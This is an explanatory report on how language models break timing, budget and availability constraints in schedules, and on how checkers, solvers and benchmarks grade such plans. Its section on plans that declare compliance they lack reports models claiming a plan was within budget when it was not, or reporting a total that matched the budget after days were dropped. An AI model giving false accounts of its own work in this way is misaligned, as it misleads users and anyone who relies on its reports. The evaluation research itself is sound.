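# Invented and unchecked constraints in language-model schedules, and how to grade plans faithfully

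## Schedules, constraints and checkers

A schedule is a list of activities, each with a place, a start time and a duration. Travel itineraries, school timetables and plans for a day of meetings are all schedules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a schedule from a request in ordinary language, and the result usually reads well. It also has to fit facts about the world, such as when the museum opens, how long the bus takes and whether the restaurant still has a table.

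A constraint is a condition that a schedule must meet. It is a hard constraint if breaking it makes the whole plan unusable, as missing a train does. A valid plan meets every hard constraint as given in the source data, which are the timetables, booking pages, maps and price lists that apply to the task.

Plans that miss this standard can do harm. *Incident 1635* (AI Incident Database, 2026) concerns a couple in Japan whose plan for a hike up Mount Misen at sunset reportedly came from ChatGPT. The chatbot allegedly told them that the last ropeway down left at 17:30, but by the time they got to the top the service had stopped for the day, and they were stranded.

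In this report, a checker is the program, language model or person that decides whether a plan is good enough. Checkers make mistakes, so a reported success rate depends on the checker as well as on the model.

### The four timing constraints

Activity i starts at s_i, lasts d_i and finishes at f_i = s_i + d_i. Four constraints govern the timing of a day. They are based on *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks about city trips.

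- Available slot: s_i ∈ R_i. Where a place takes bookings, the activity must start at one of the times still on offer, the set R_i. If a guided tour runs at 14:00 and 16:00, nobody can join it at 15:00. If the 14:00 tour sells out, 14:00 drops out of R_i.
- Opening hours: [s_i, f_i] ⊆ W_i. The whole visit, and not only its start, must lie within a period W_i when the place is open. A restaurant that closes between 15:00 and 18:00 has two such periods, and a meal has to fit inside one of them.
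- Minimum duration: d_i ≥ p_i. The visit must last at least p_i minutes. The figure can depend on the visitor, since a thorough tour of a museum takes longer than a quick look.
- Travel: s_j ≥ f_i + τ_ij + δ_j. If activity j comes straight after activity i, it cannot start until i has finished, the traveller has covered the distance between them (τ_ij) and an arrival buffer has passed (δ_j). The buffer allows for queues, security screening and ticket checks.

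The travel constraint is the one that links activities. A late finish at one stop pushes back the earliest possible start at the next, and the delay can continue through the rest of the day.

Other test sets contain similar rules. *DeepPlanning* (2026) requires meals to last one to two hours and fall within the restaurant's opening hours. It also requires separate buffer entries around intercity transport, such as 40 minutes to leave a plane and collect baggage. *PlanningBench* (2026) covers delivery routes and vehicle dispatch as well as travel, and its constraints include time windows and buffer time between tasks for preparation, rest or cleaning up. In an office, R_i would be the times when everyone's calendar is free, and τ_ij would be the walking time between two meeting rooms.

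Some of these numbers are more certain than others. A museum publishes its opening hours, but the length of its security queue has to be judged from visitors' experience. A test set still has to fix every number so that plans can be marked definitely right or wrong. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 800 trip-planning tasks built on a synthetic database, sets the time for an overland journey at 15 minutes plus one minute per kilometre, with a minimum of 45 minutes. Whether a plan is valid therefore depends on the source data it is checked against.

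### Example: a museum, a lunch and a train

The following day out is made up. A traveller asks a language model for a plan and gets the one in the middle column.

| Activity | The plan | The source data |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10:00 to 12:00 | Ticket for 10:00; minimum visit 120 minutes |
| Lunch | 12:15 to 13:30 | Restaurant open 12:00 to 15:00, no booking needed; 25 minutes from the museum; buffer of 5 minutes |
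| Train | Departs 15:20 | 30 minutes from the restaurant to the station; buffer of 20 minutes |

Most of this is correct. The museum visit starts at the ticket time and lasts exactly long enough, and lunch falls within opening hours. The traveller leaves the restaurant at 13:30, and adding 30 and 20 minutes gives 14:20, an hour before the train.

The plan is invalid because lunch starts at 12:15, which is 15 minutes too early. The museum visit ends at 12:00, the transfer takes 25 minutes and the buffer is 5 minutes, so lunch can start at 12:30 at the earliest.

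In this case a real traveller would start the meal late but lose nothing, because the day has an hour to spare. If the table were booked, the same slip might make them miss the meal, and on a tighter afternoon it would make them miss the train.

Now suppose the model also writes "10-minute transfer" beside the lunch entry. Then 12:00 + 10 + 5 = 12:15, and the plan is internally consistent. A person who reads only the plan, or a program that recalculates it from the plan's own figures, will find nothing wrong. They can find the error only by comparing the 10 minutes with a map.

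The traveller can repair the plan by moving lunch, without changing its length or the museum visit. Lunch cannot start before 12:30, and it must end by 14:30 because the traveller needs 50 minutes before the 15:20 train. A 75-minute lunch can therefore start at any time from 12:30 to 13:15. (The restaurant's closing time would allow a start as late as 13:45, so it makes no difference here.) Even if the traveller considers only quarter hours, there are four right answers: 12:30, 12:45, 13:00 and 13:15.

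If the train left at 14:30 instead, lunch would have to end by 13:40, but a 75-minute lunch could not finish before 13:45. The correct response would be to tell the traveller that the lunch doesn't fit. Qi and colleagues deliberately include 267 impossible requests among their 800 tasks. No valid plan exists for these because the request names a hotel or other item missing from the database, a flight route does not exist, or the budget is too small. A model passes such a task only if it refuses and gives the right reason.

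### Invented values, unverified constraints and plain violations

A lunch at 12:15 can come about in different ways, and they call for different remedies.

The model may have had the correct 25-minute figure available and still written 12:15. This would be a plain violation, since the plan breaks a constraint whose value is correct.

Alternatively, the model may have had no figure for the transfer and made up the 10 minutes. This is an invented constraint value, meaning a time, duration, price or availability that the plan relies on but no source supports. Some writers call it a hallucinated constraint. An invented value can be harmless. If the model had guessed 30 minutes and put lunch at 12:35, the plan would have been valid by luck.

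A constraint is unverified if no step in the process has compared it with the source data, whether or not the plan happens to meet it. The lucky lunch at 12:35 depends on an unverified constraint, and another seems to have led to the walk down from Mount Misen. ChatGPT may have invented the 17:30 departure or taken it from an outdated page, but reportedly nobody checked it against the operator's timetable before the climb.

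Requests that leave out essential figures encourage models to invent them. For example, a model given neither a map nor a transfer time can only guess the time or ask for it. According to *PlanningBench*, "core parameters should not be left for the model to invent", and a task should at least state its entities, resources, times and boundaries explicitly.

A model may not look at the data it is given. Qi and colleagues gave 15 models a free tool that returned the exact minimum travel time between two places, the same figure their checker later used. On average, the models used the tool in 54.6% of task attempts and looked up no travel times in the rest. Grok-4.3 used it in 1.5% of attempts.

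Looking things up was not enough either. Qwen3-Next-80B used the tool on 95.6% of tasks, the highest share of any model, and failed the travel-time test on 93.8%. Many of these failures are probably plain violations, but it is hard to say how many. The tool-use figures count every task on which a model used the tool at least once, and a trip has several legs, so a model may have looked up one leg and guessed the next.

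### How a checker goes wrong

A plan is either valid or invalid, and a checker either passes it or fails it. That gives four outcomes, two of which are errors.

| | Checker passes the plan | Checker fails the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | Correct | False reject |
| Invalid plan | False accept | Correct |

The false-accept rate is the share of invalid plans that the checker passes. The false-reject rate is the share of valid plans that it fails. The share of passed plans that are invalid also depends on how many invalid plans reach the checker, so a false-accept rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of passed plans are invalid.

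The terms "false accept" and "false reject" come from identity checks. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the *false accept rate (FAR)* entry covers wrongful claims of identity that a system confirms, and the *false reject rate* entry covers truthful claims that it denies. These terms are safer than the more familiar "false positive", which is ambiguous for plans. In NIST's *False Positive* entry, it usually means a false alarm, such as when a security tool flags harmless content. For a schedule, a false alarm would be a false reject, but a reader who takes "positive" to mean that the plan passed would understand a false accept.

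A sound checker never passes an invalid plan. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a planner (a program that produces plans) sound if it is guaranteed to return only valid plans, and complete if it is guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists. Language models are not sound planners, so Katz and colleagues argue that anyone who plans with one must pair it with a separate, sound validator. They also warn of "falsely validated outcomes" when the checking is embedded in task-specific code and omits a test, such as whether the plan uses only actions the task allows.

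A sound checker can still be useless, since a checker that fails every plan is sound. A lenient checker errs in the opposite direction and has a high false-accept rate.

The museum example produces both errors:

- One checker recalculates the timings from the figures in the plan. It reads "10-minute transfer", finds that 12:15 is late enough and passes an invalid plan. This is a false accept.
- Another checker holds a stored solution, known as a reference plan, with lunch at 12:30, and passes only plans that match it. It rightly fails the lunch at 12:15, but it also fails a lunch at 12:45. This is a false reject.

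The second checker is sound if its reference plan is valid and it compares every detail, but it rejects most correct plans. Because one problem can have several correct plans, *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) instead used VAL, a program that tests each plan against a formal description of the problem.

Even when a checker tests the constraints directly, someone must decide how strict each one should be. The checker in TREK treats a missing or unreadable visit time as a violation, so that a model cannot gain by leaving times out. It is more lenient on minimum durations, requiring only the full minimum or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter. Qi and colleagues chose this rule after finding that the full minimums in their database would have failed 26% of the timed visits in their own reference plans, which human reviewers had vetted. Under this rule, a one-hour stop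 at the museum in the example would pass, although the source data give a two-hour minimum.

The change removed false rejects if the minimum is only advice to visitors, but let in false accepts if it is a hard constraint. Somebody has to decide which it is before the checker runs.

### Where errors enter

In the slides for their paper, Katz and colleagues divide the work into a task, a formalism, a planner, a validator and a report. Separating six stages is useful for schedules written by language models, though not every system has all six.

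1. Reading the data. The model never opens the page with the 25-minute transfer, or takes a sold-out slot for a free one.
2. Building the plan. The model has the right numbers and still puts lunch at 12:15.
3. Writing constraints for a solver. In some systems the model does not choose the times. It translates the request into code or logic, a step called formalisation, and a solver searches for times that satisfy the result. If the model leaves out the transfer, the solver may put lunch at 12:00 and correctly report that every constraint it received holds.
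4. Reading the answer. An answer reader, which may be a program or another model, turns free text into the fields that the checker tests. In TravelPlanner, an older set of travel tasks, the model GPT-4-Turbo does this before the scripted checks run, as Qi and colleagues point out. If the reader records a 12:45 lunch as 12:15, a valid plan fails.
5. Checking. The checker omits a constraint, believes the plan's own figures or insists on a stored answer. NATURAL PLAN, a set of trip, meeting and calendar tasks, scores by exact match.
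6. Scoring. Somebody turns passes and failures into a number. The table for the museum example holds six constraints: two fixed times, one minimum duration, one set of opening hours and two transfers. The original plan meets five of them. A score that averages over constraints gives it 83%. The feasibility rate, which is the share of tasks for which the returned plan meets every hard constraint, counts it as a failure.

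## How language models come to break timing and availability constraints

Most errors in a schedule begin while the model reads the data or builds the plan. The documented cases fall into five kinds, which the table illustrates with the museum, lunch and train from the earlier example.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The model misreads or invents a value | The plan allows 10 minutes for the 25-minute transfer to the restaurant |
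| The model has the right values but does not carry their consequences forward | The museum ticket changes from 10:00 to 10:30, but lunch stays at 12:30 when it should move to 13:00 |
| The model loses a constraint among many | The plan leaves out the 20-minute buffer at the station |
| The plan declares compliance it lacks | The plan ends with "all transfers fit", although lunch starts 15 minutes too early |
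| The model notices a flaw and leaves it in | The model's reasoning mentions that 12:15 is too early, but the final plan still has lunch at 12:15 |

Better data can fix the first failure but does little for the second. Researchers often can't tell from a finished plan which one occurred, so they have to remove one possible cause at a time or read the model's working.

### Misread and invented values

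When a language model invents a place, any opening times or travel times it gives for that place are invented too. Two hikers in Peru paid an extra $160 to visit the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which an AI tool had recommended and which does not exist. A local guide warned them as they were setting off, and later told the story to the BBC. ChinaTechNews' *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026) retells it and adds that the hike would have left them at 4,000 metres without a phone signal.

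*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often models invent values when they have no data. It tested seven models on 1,150 requests for trips between ten Chinese cities. The prompts told each model that it had "a complete database" of places in the destination city but did not supply one. Apart from the stations to use, the models had to produce nearly everything from memory, including prices, opening hours and journey times.

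With the simplest prompt, between 2.5% (Qwen3-8B) and 4.5% (GPT-5-chat) of the recommended attractions were missing from the researchers' database. Some of these may be real places, since the database lists only 3,411 attractions. Journey times between cities were off by an average of 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, equivalent to 42 minutes on a five-hour train ride, and 33% for Qwen3-8B.

Visits outside opening hours look rarer, at 3% to 6%, but Chen and colleagues count only visits that fall entirely outside those hours. A visit from 16:30 to 18:30 at a museum that closes at 17:00 would not count as a violation.

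Giving the model tools seems to help. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Code, an agent that can call tools, on about 250 of the requests. It recommended no fictitious attractions, and its journey times were off by less than 5%. The agent used a newer Claude model than the main experiment, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the tools.

A model can misread data even when it has been given them. *WorldTravel* measures this by giving models the same 150 tasks in two forms, with 30 tasks each for Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Each task has 10 to 23 constraints, with an average of more than 15, and 6 to 13 of them are hard constraints on timing. The others concern prices and the choice of hotel, and a plan can get those wrong and still count as feasible.

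The constraints are tightly coupled, so a decision about one activity limits the choices for others. The researchers created this coupling by blocking time slots and cutting ticket numbers, often until only one valid itinerary remained, which makes these plans more constrained than an ordinary city trip.

Models collect the data by calling tools, up to 30 times per task. In the text setting, the tools return written descriptions. In the web-page setting, they return screenshots from a set of about 2,000 pages that imitate booking sites, travel guides, menus and transport tables. Unavailable slots appear in grey, and models are told not to choose them or make up information.

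| Model | Feasibility rate from text | Feasibility rate from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 2.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00% | 2.67% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.67% | 4.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.00% | 1.33% |

Three other models took only the text version: DeepSeek v3.2 reached 14.00%, GLM-4.6 8.00% and Qwen-3-A235B 2.67%. All of these models date from 2025.

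GPT-5.2, the best model, produced a feasible plan for 49 tasks from text and 29 from web pages. Five people with graduate-level education reached 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks, far better than any model, but their failures suggest that the tasks leave little room for error.

How well a model plans from text is a poor guide to how well it reads web pages. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro when planning from text, but Gemini 3 Pro solved three times as many tasks as GPT-5.1 when working from web pages.

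Some details on the pages are harder to interpret than grey buttons. In Rome, one page may link a performance to an institution while another shows that it takes place in a different building. Colours may indicate which languages a tour slot supports. Some pages do not give the length of a performance, so the model has to work out whether it is an opera or a ballet and estimate how long it will last. The task requires this estimate, so the model would be wrong to refuse to make one.

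An agent may also find a detail that doesn't fit the request and accept it without searching again, a failure that *VeriTrip* (2026) describes.

### Correct values, wrong consequences

Two failed plans in *WorldTravel* show that it can be hard to tell a reading error from a planning error. In one, an exhibition tour was available at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, but the model scheduled the visit for the morning. In the other, the user asked for an in-depth tour, which takes four to five hours, but the model allowed two. The model may have misread the pages, or it may have read them correctly and then run out of time in the schedule.

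To separate these causes, the researchers put every slot, opening period, minimum duration, travel time and buffer directly into the prompt, so the model no longer had to find any of them. They did this for 30 tasks, each with five activities at fixed times.

| Model | Finding the values itself | Values supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.67% | 36.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.67% | 20.00% |
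| GPT-5.1 | 13.33% | 16.67% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 13.33% | 3.33% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 10.00% | 10.00% |

GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 30 tasks whether or not it was given the missing values. With the values, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each solved one more task, and Doubao 1.8 Pro solved three fewer. A sample of 30 is too small to detect modest changes, but the lack of a large gain suggests that missing values were not the main obstacle.

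Reading web pages may still be important despite this result. The comparison appears to start from the text setting, since DeepSeek v3.2 took only that version, and a model working from text doesn't have to read screenshots. Planning seems to be a separate obstacle that remains even when a model can read the pages.

Planning is difficult because activities depend on each other. Booking the museum for 10:30 pushes lunch past noon and shortens the afternoon, which may rule out the only available tour. A model that picks the best slot for each activity separately can end up with reasonable choices that don't fit together. *DeepPlanning* similarly distinguishes reasoning within one part of a task from optimising the whole plan.

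Choosing starting times is the hardest step. Across seven models working from text, an average of 27% of plans met every constraint on slots and opening hours, compared with 40% for arriving early enough and 42% for staying long enough. GPT-5.2 got all the slots and opening hours right on 51 of the 150 tasks, and 49 of those plans were feasible overall, so it rarely failed on anything else once it had found starting times that worked.

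### Constraints lost among many

The more constraints a task has, the more chances there are to miss one. In *WorldTravel*, the feasibility rate in the text setting falls sharply as the number of hard constraints grows:

| Hard constraints in the task | Average feasibility rate |
|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 36.3% |
| 8 to 9 | 18.3% |
| 10 to 11 | 3.4% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% |

Some decline in the feasibility rate is inevitable as constraints are added. If a model met each constraint independently with the same probability p, it would meet all n of them with probability pⁿ. A feasibility rate of 36.3% at six or seven constraints would then imply that p is about 86%. With that p, the rate at ten or eleven constraints would be about 20%, but the observed average is 3.4%.

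So simple accumulation alone does not explain the result. One explanation is that the constraints are coupled, so repairing one violation can cause another. Tasks with more constraints may also be harder in other ways, such as having fewer free slots. The researchers did not vary the number of constraints while holding everything else fixed.

They describe a threshold at about ten constraints, but its position depends on the model. GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% up to nine constraints and still scored 13.5% at ten or eleven, while GLM-4.6 fell from 28.1% at six or seven to zero at ten or eleven.

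The prices and hotels make less difference. When the researchers told models to ignore them and concentrate on timing, GPT-5.2 solved only one more task in the text setting, but Doubao 1.8 Pro rose from 8.67% to 18.00%.

Long plans can also lead models to break constraints. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for violations that accumulate as a planner works through a trip and its context grows. In an analysis of 200 failures, the most common was going over budget, at 34%. A budget is easy to exceed this way because it covers the whole trip, and each day's spending can look reasonable by itself. Dividing the planning among several agents reduced budget overruns from 12.5% to 4.1%.

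Sometimes users don't state a constraint in their request. Florence has sights with many stairs, and a planner should avoid sending an elderly visitor up them even if the user doesn't mention stairs. According to gentic.news, Bo-Wen Zhang, Jin Ye and colleagues found in 2026 that models extract explicit constraints well but struggle to infer implicit ones.

#### Rewording the same problem

If a model overlooks constraints because of where they appear in a prompt, changing their order should change the result. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested this on 1,132 scheduling problems. A program used fixed templates to turn the problems, which come from standard benchmarks for scheduling programs, into English. Two reviewers compared 100 of the English versions with the originals and found no errors of meaning.

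The templates allow three kinds of change:

- Order: the same constraints appear in a different sequence. One small problem with six jobs can appear in 720 orders.
- Theme: a factory batch that spends three time units in a paint booth becomes a shipment that spends three time units in a freight lane.
- Phrasing: the sentences change, but the facts remain the same.

None of these affects which schedules are valid, so a reliable planner should do equally well on every version.

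The test covered thirteen models, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026. They had no tools or solvers, and the instructions told them to output only the schedule, without explanation or reasoning. Sharma and Sharma used default settings and left extended reasoning modes to future work. The results may therefore understate what the same models can do when allowed to reason more.

With all three changes applied, GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%, and the average was 15.2%. These rates varied widely between families of problems.

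| Family | Problems | Average number of constraints | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: jobs pass through machines in a fixed order | 262 | 696 | 98.1% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Projects with one way to do each activity | 400 | 322 | 22.0% | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| Projects with several ways to do each activity | 300 | 740 | 56.7% | 49.7% | 17.5% |
| University timetables | 21 | 157 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
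| Nurse rosters, INRC collection | 69 | 107 | 63.8% | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| Nurse rosters, NSPLib collection | 80 | 30 | 91.2% | 85.0% | 29.2% |

The number of constraints isn't the only source of difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the job-shop problems, which have about 700 constraints each, but only one of the 21 university timetables, which have about 157 each. An overall score can also hide a model's strength on one type of problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 4.9% overall but 69.6% on the INRC nurse rosters, where it beat GPT-5.5.

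The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because these projects have no deadline and a valid schedule is easy to construct by doing one activity at a time in a permitted order. But the models also had to make the schedule as short as possible. In trying to run activities at the same time, they presumably overlapped some that needed the same resources or started some before the work they depended on had finished.

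Sharma and Sharma measured the effect of wording by comparing the plain and fully changed versions of 470 problems. The average feasibility rate fell from 26.1% to 21.5%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 84.0% to 61.5%, and most of that loss came from the two project families. Its rate dropped from 82% to 20% in the project family with only one way to do each activity, but stayed at 98% on job-shop problems.

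The next step was to find out which change was responsible. A model's answers can shift whenever a prompt changes, so the researchers first needed a noise floor, a measure of how much results vary between equivalent versions. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each problem, divide the number of hard-constraint violations by the number of assignments in the schedule. This gives a violation rate.
2. For each kind of change, produce three random versions of 150 problems and record how far the violation rate moves between them. This is the noise floor.
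3. Record how far the violation rate moves between the plain version and the changed version of all 470 problems.
4. Count the change as having an effect only if the median movement in step 3 is reliably larger than the median movement in step 2, using a 95% confidence interval.

Reordering passed this test for five of the thirteen models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. New phrasing passed only for Llama 4 Maverick, and new themes passed for none of the models. For Llama 4 Maverick, reordering changed the median violation rate by 0.116, compared with a noise floor of 0.075.

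A change can fail the test and still have an effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's violation rate shifted by 0.033 between the plain version and a themed one, and by 0.089 between one theme and another. Themes did affect its schedules, but going from plain to themed changed the violation rate no more than switching themes did.

The reason order matters most is less certain. A model that writes a schedule straight out may place activities roughly in the order it reads about them, so a different order would lead to different early choices and different conflicts later. This would fit the finding that results improve on some problems and get worse on others. Sharma and Sharma examine only the finished schedules, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

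GPT-5.5's median shift was zero for each of the three changes alone, yet it lost 22.5 percentage points when they were combined. The median can be zero even when a minority of problems shift a lot, and the changes may also reinforce each other. There is no separate noise floor for the combination. A test that uses only one wording of each problem would miss the effect.

### Plans that declare compliance they lack

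A model may state that its plan meets the user's requirements. Chen and colleagues used an answer form in which the model had to enter a total cost and then state, true or false, whether the plan was within budget.

One request had a budget of 3,000 RMB. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, gave a total of 2,930 RMB and wrote that the plan complied. But the item costs it listed added up to 5,420 RMB, including 4,000 RMB for flights.

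Anyone could find this error by adding up the items, although the prices themselves came from the model's memory and would still need checking.

The form may have contributed to the problem. It puts the total and the budget statement before the hotel, transport and daily activities. Language models write from beginning to end, so a model that fills in the form directly writes the total before it has listed the costs. Putting the items first would be safer, and having a program calculate the total would be safer still.

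In another case, GPT-4o had to plan a seven-day trip on a budget of 4,200 RMB. When prompted to reason step by step, it left out days 4 to 6 and reported a cost of exactly 4,200 RMB. With the simpler prompt, it planned all seven days for 4,130 RMB. The exact match suggests that the model may have copied the budget instead of adding up the costs, though the case study does not show whether it did.

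These individual plans do not show how common false declarations are, but they come from a test in which going over budget was normal. With the simplest prompt, only 16.8% of Qwen3-8B's plans and 38.3% of GPT-4o's stayed within budget, the lowest and highest shares among the models tested. A rule-based program that Chen and colleagues wrote for comparison stayed within budget on 92.2% of requests, so most of the budgets were achievable.

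### Flaws noticed but not corrected

Chen and colleagues tried Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises its first draft and then writes a new version. For one request of medium difficulty, the model correctly identified a serious timing flaw in its draft, but its final plan still had both days ending between 01:00 and 01:30.

The paper does not name the model in this case. The four models run with Reflexion all date from 2024 or 2025, and their overall results suggest that the added criticism helped little. The table compares Reflexion with ReAct, in which the model works through the problem in rounds without a separate critique.

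| Model | Plans within budget, ReAct | Plans within budget, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.2% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 36.5% | 37.0% |

Three of the models barely changed, and Qwen3-8B got worse.

Part of the reason may be that the models had no outside data to check their plans against. ReAct normally alternates between reasoning and looking things up, but here the prompt had the model generate the results itself, as a "solution or data estimation". Without outside data, a model can still detect that a day shouldn't end at one in the morning, but it can't find a wrong closing time by rereading its own estimate.

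A flaw can survive even after the model has found it, and lack of data does not explain this. Correcting one scheduled time often means moving everything that follows, so the model may have to rebuild the day and can make new errors in doing so. The work by Zhang, Ye and colleagues separates finding errors from correcting them, and gentic.news reports that self-correction showed both "excessive sensitivity and erroneous persistence", which presumably mean changing parts that were already right and keeping parts that were wrong.

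A correct remark in the model's reasoning is no evidence that its plan is correct, so anyone checking a schedule has to check the final version.

### Results for newer models

Most of these figures are for models that now have successors. The newest model in *WorldTravel* is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the cases from Chen and colleagues involve even older models.

Performance has since improved. Qwen (2026), the team behind Alibaba's models, publishes a DeepPlanning leaderboard with scores averaged over four runs. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22.7% of the travel tasks without error, GPT-5.2 completed 35.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, completed 61.5%. The two Claude models ran with different settings, so the newer model may not account for the whole gain.

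As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published travel-planning or timetabling results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The nearest figures are for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which scored 76.87% and 74.53% in *MobilePA-Bench* (2026). That benchmark tests phone assistants on abilities such as tool use and memory. It does not show how often the newer models would book a sold-out slot or miss a closing time.

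## When the model writes the constraints down wrongly for a solver

A language model can have every value right and still fail to combine them into a workable schedule. One remedy is formalisation, in which the model writes down the constraints and a solver searches for times that satisfy them. The solver won't drop a constraint partway through a long day's schedule, but it applies only the constraints the model wrote down.

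### What the solver guarantees

The process has four steps:

1. The model decides which quantities are unknown, such as the start of lunch.
2. It writes each constraint as code.
3. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints.
4. The model or a simple program turns those values into a readable plan.

In step 2, the model can write ordinary Python that includes its own search procedure, or it can write constraints for an existing solver. Researchers often use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes logical conditions about numbers and other data and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. Z3 is a popular example.

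For the day out with the museum, the lunch and the train, let x be the start of a 75-minute lunch. A correct translation contains these constraints:

- Transfer from the museum: x ≥ 12:00 + 25 min + 5 min
- Opening hours: x ≥ 12:00 and x + 75 min ≤ 15:00
- Train: x + 75 min + 30 min + 20 min ≤ 15:20

Now suppose the model writes 10 minutes for the transfer instead of 25. The solver looks for the earliest possible lunch and returns 12:15. That time is optimal under the constraints in the code, but the traveller can't get to lunch by then.

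| Transfer in the code | Lunch times the solver allows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes (correct) | 12:30 to 13:15 | Every answer is valid |
| 10 minutes | 12:15 to 13:15 | Answers before 12:30 are invalid |
| Left out | 12:00 to 13:15 | Answers before 12:30 are invalid |
| 40 minutes | 12:45 to 13:15 | Every answer is valid, but the solver misses some good ones |
| 75 minutes | None | The solver reports that no plan exists |

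With the 10-minute transfer, a solver that may return any permitted time could pick 12:45 and be right by luck. If it has to find the earliest time, it will always pick 12:15. Optimising moves a plan to the edge of what the constraints allow, so a wrong constraint does more damage.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines the two ways a translation can fail. A translation is unsound if it allows something the user did not intend, and incomplete if it rules out something the user did intend. The 10-minute version is unsound and the 40-minute version is incomplete. No program can fully check for either failure, because only the user knows what they meant.

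### Formalising compared with solving directly

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested whether formalising helps with everyday scheduling. They sampled 100 problems from each of three NATURAL PLAN tasks (calendar scheduling, trip planning and meeting planning) and 100 logic-grid puzzles from another collection. For the three scheduling tasks, they wrote out every constraint by hand and accepted any plan that met them all.

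Four of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each model tried to solve the problems in three ways, which were answering directly, writing Python programs and writing code for Z3. In some runs, a model could revise its code up to five times if the program crashed or found no plan.

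The paper's account of the result has changed between versions. In the February 2026 version, the abstract described formalising and direct solving as on par, while the conclusion said that formalising consistently did worse. The abstract of the August version, retitled *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, reports that formalising did worse in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task. The body gives 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the other two models, a total of 16 rather than 15.

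The discrepancy of one hardly matters, since formalising lost in roughly two-thirds of the combinations whichever count is used. But the counts don't show how large the losses were, and the results depended on the task. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, direct solving did better than formalising on trip planning but worse on meeting planning.

In this study, accuracy fell with both approaches as the number of constraints grew, even though formalising leaves the searching to the solver. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) reports a much better result for BlocksWorld, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, which some models formalised perfectly even when the blocks had up to 10¹⁶⁵ possible arrangements.

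The two findings may be compatible. BlocksWorld applies the same few rules to every block, so a bigger puzzle needs more of the same code. A bigger calendar contains more individual facts, and the model has to copy each one correctly. The BlocksWorld work also found that formalising becomes harder when one line of a request expands into many lines of code. In a staff roster, a rule such as "nobody works two nights in a row" expands this way because it applies to every person and every pair of consecutive nights.

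### Errors that the solver cannot report

A program written by a model can crash, report that no plan exists, return a wrong plan or return a correct one. Amonkar and colleagues found that having the model revise its program removed most of the crashes and "no plan" results. Revision did not correct wrong plans, because when a program runs and returns a plan, nothing signals to the model that the program needs revising.

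The researchers examined 80 failures by hand, half from Qwen3 and half from GPT-5, and sorted them into missing constraints, wrongly stated constraints and faulty use of the solver. Most were wrongly stated constraints, including 95% of Qwen3's failures. Some were simple copying errors. For example, one program treated a start time as an end time.

The sample has only five failures for each combination of task, type of code and model. It is good evidence that wrongly stated constraints are a common problem, but it is too small for a precise estimate of how common.

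Some programs contained no constraints. In one case, o3-mini had to plan 16 days in Bucharest, Lyon and Porto. It worked out in its comments that the flights should be on days 7 and 13, then wrote code that only printed that itinerary. The itinerary was correct, but the program had nothing to solve, so the answer was no safer than one written in plain text.

A solver's "no plan" message may mean that the model wrote a constraint down wrongly or that the request is impossible. *SemOPT* (2026), which concerns optimisation problems, groups the message with crashes as a failure that the solver exposes. That grouping is suitable when every problem has a solution, which the calendar prompts in NATURAL PLAN guarantee. But some requests in TREK are impossible, and real ones may be too. If a model has to keep trying until it gets a plan, it could then loosen a correct constraint to produce one.

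For optimisation problems in general, the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors, the kind that solver messages can help fix. In one set of tests on compositional problems, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5% encoded the right problem.

A wrong translation can also be too strict, but this often does less harm, as the 40-minute transfer shows. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compared the answers from model-written programs with those a reference program allowed. For each of three models, at least 83.8% of wrong answers broke the reference constraints. Most of the rest were valid but not the best available.

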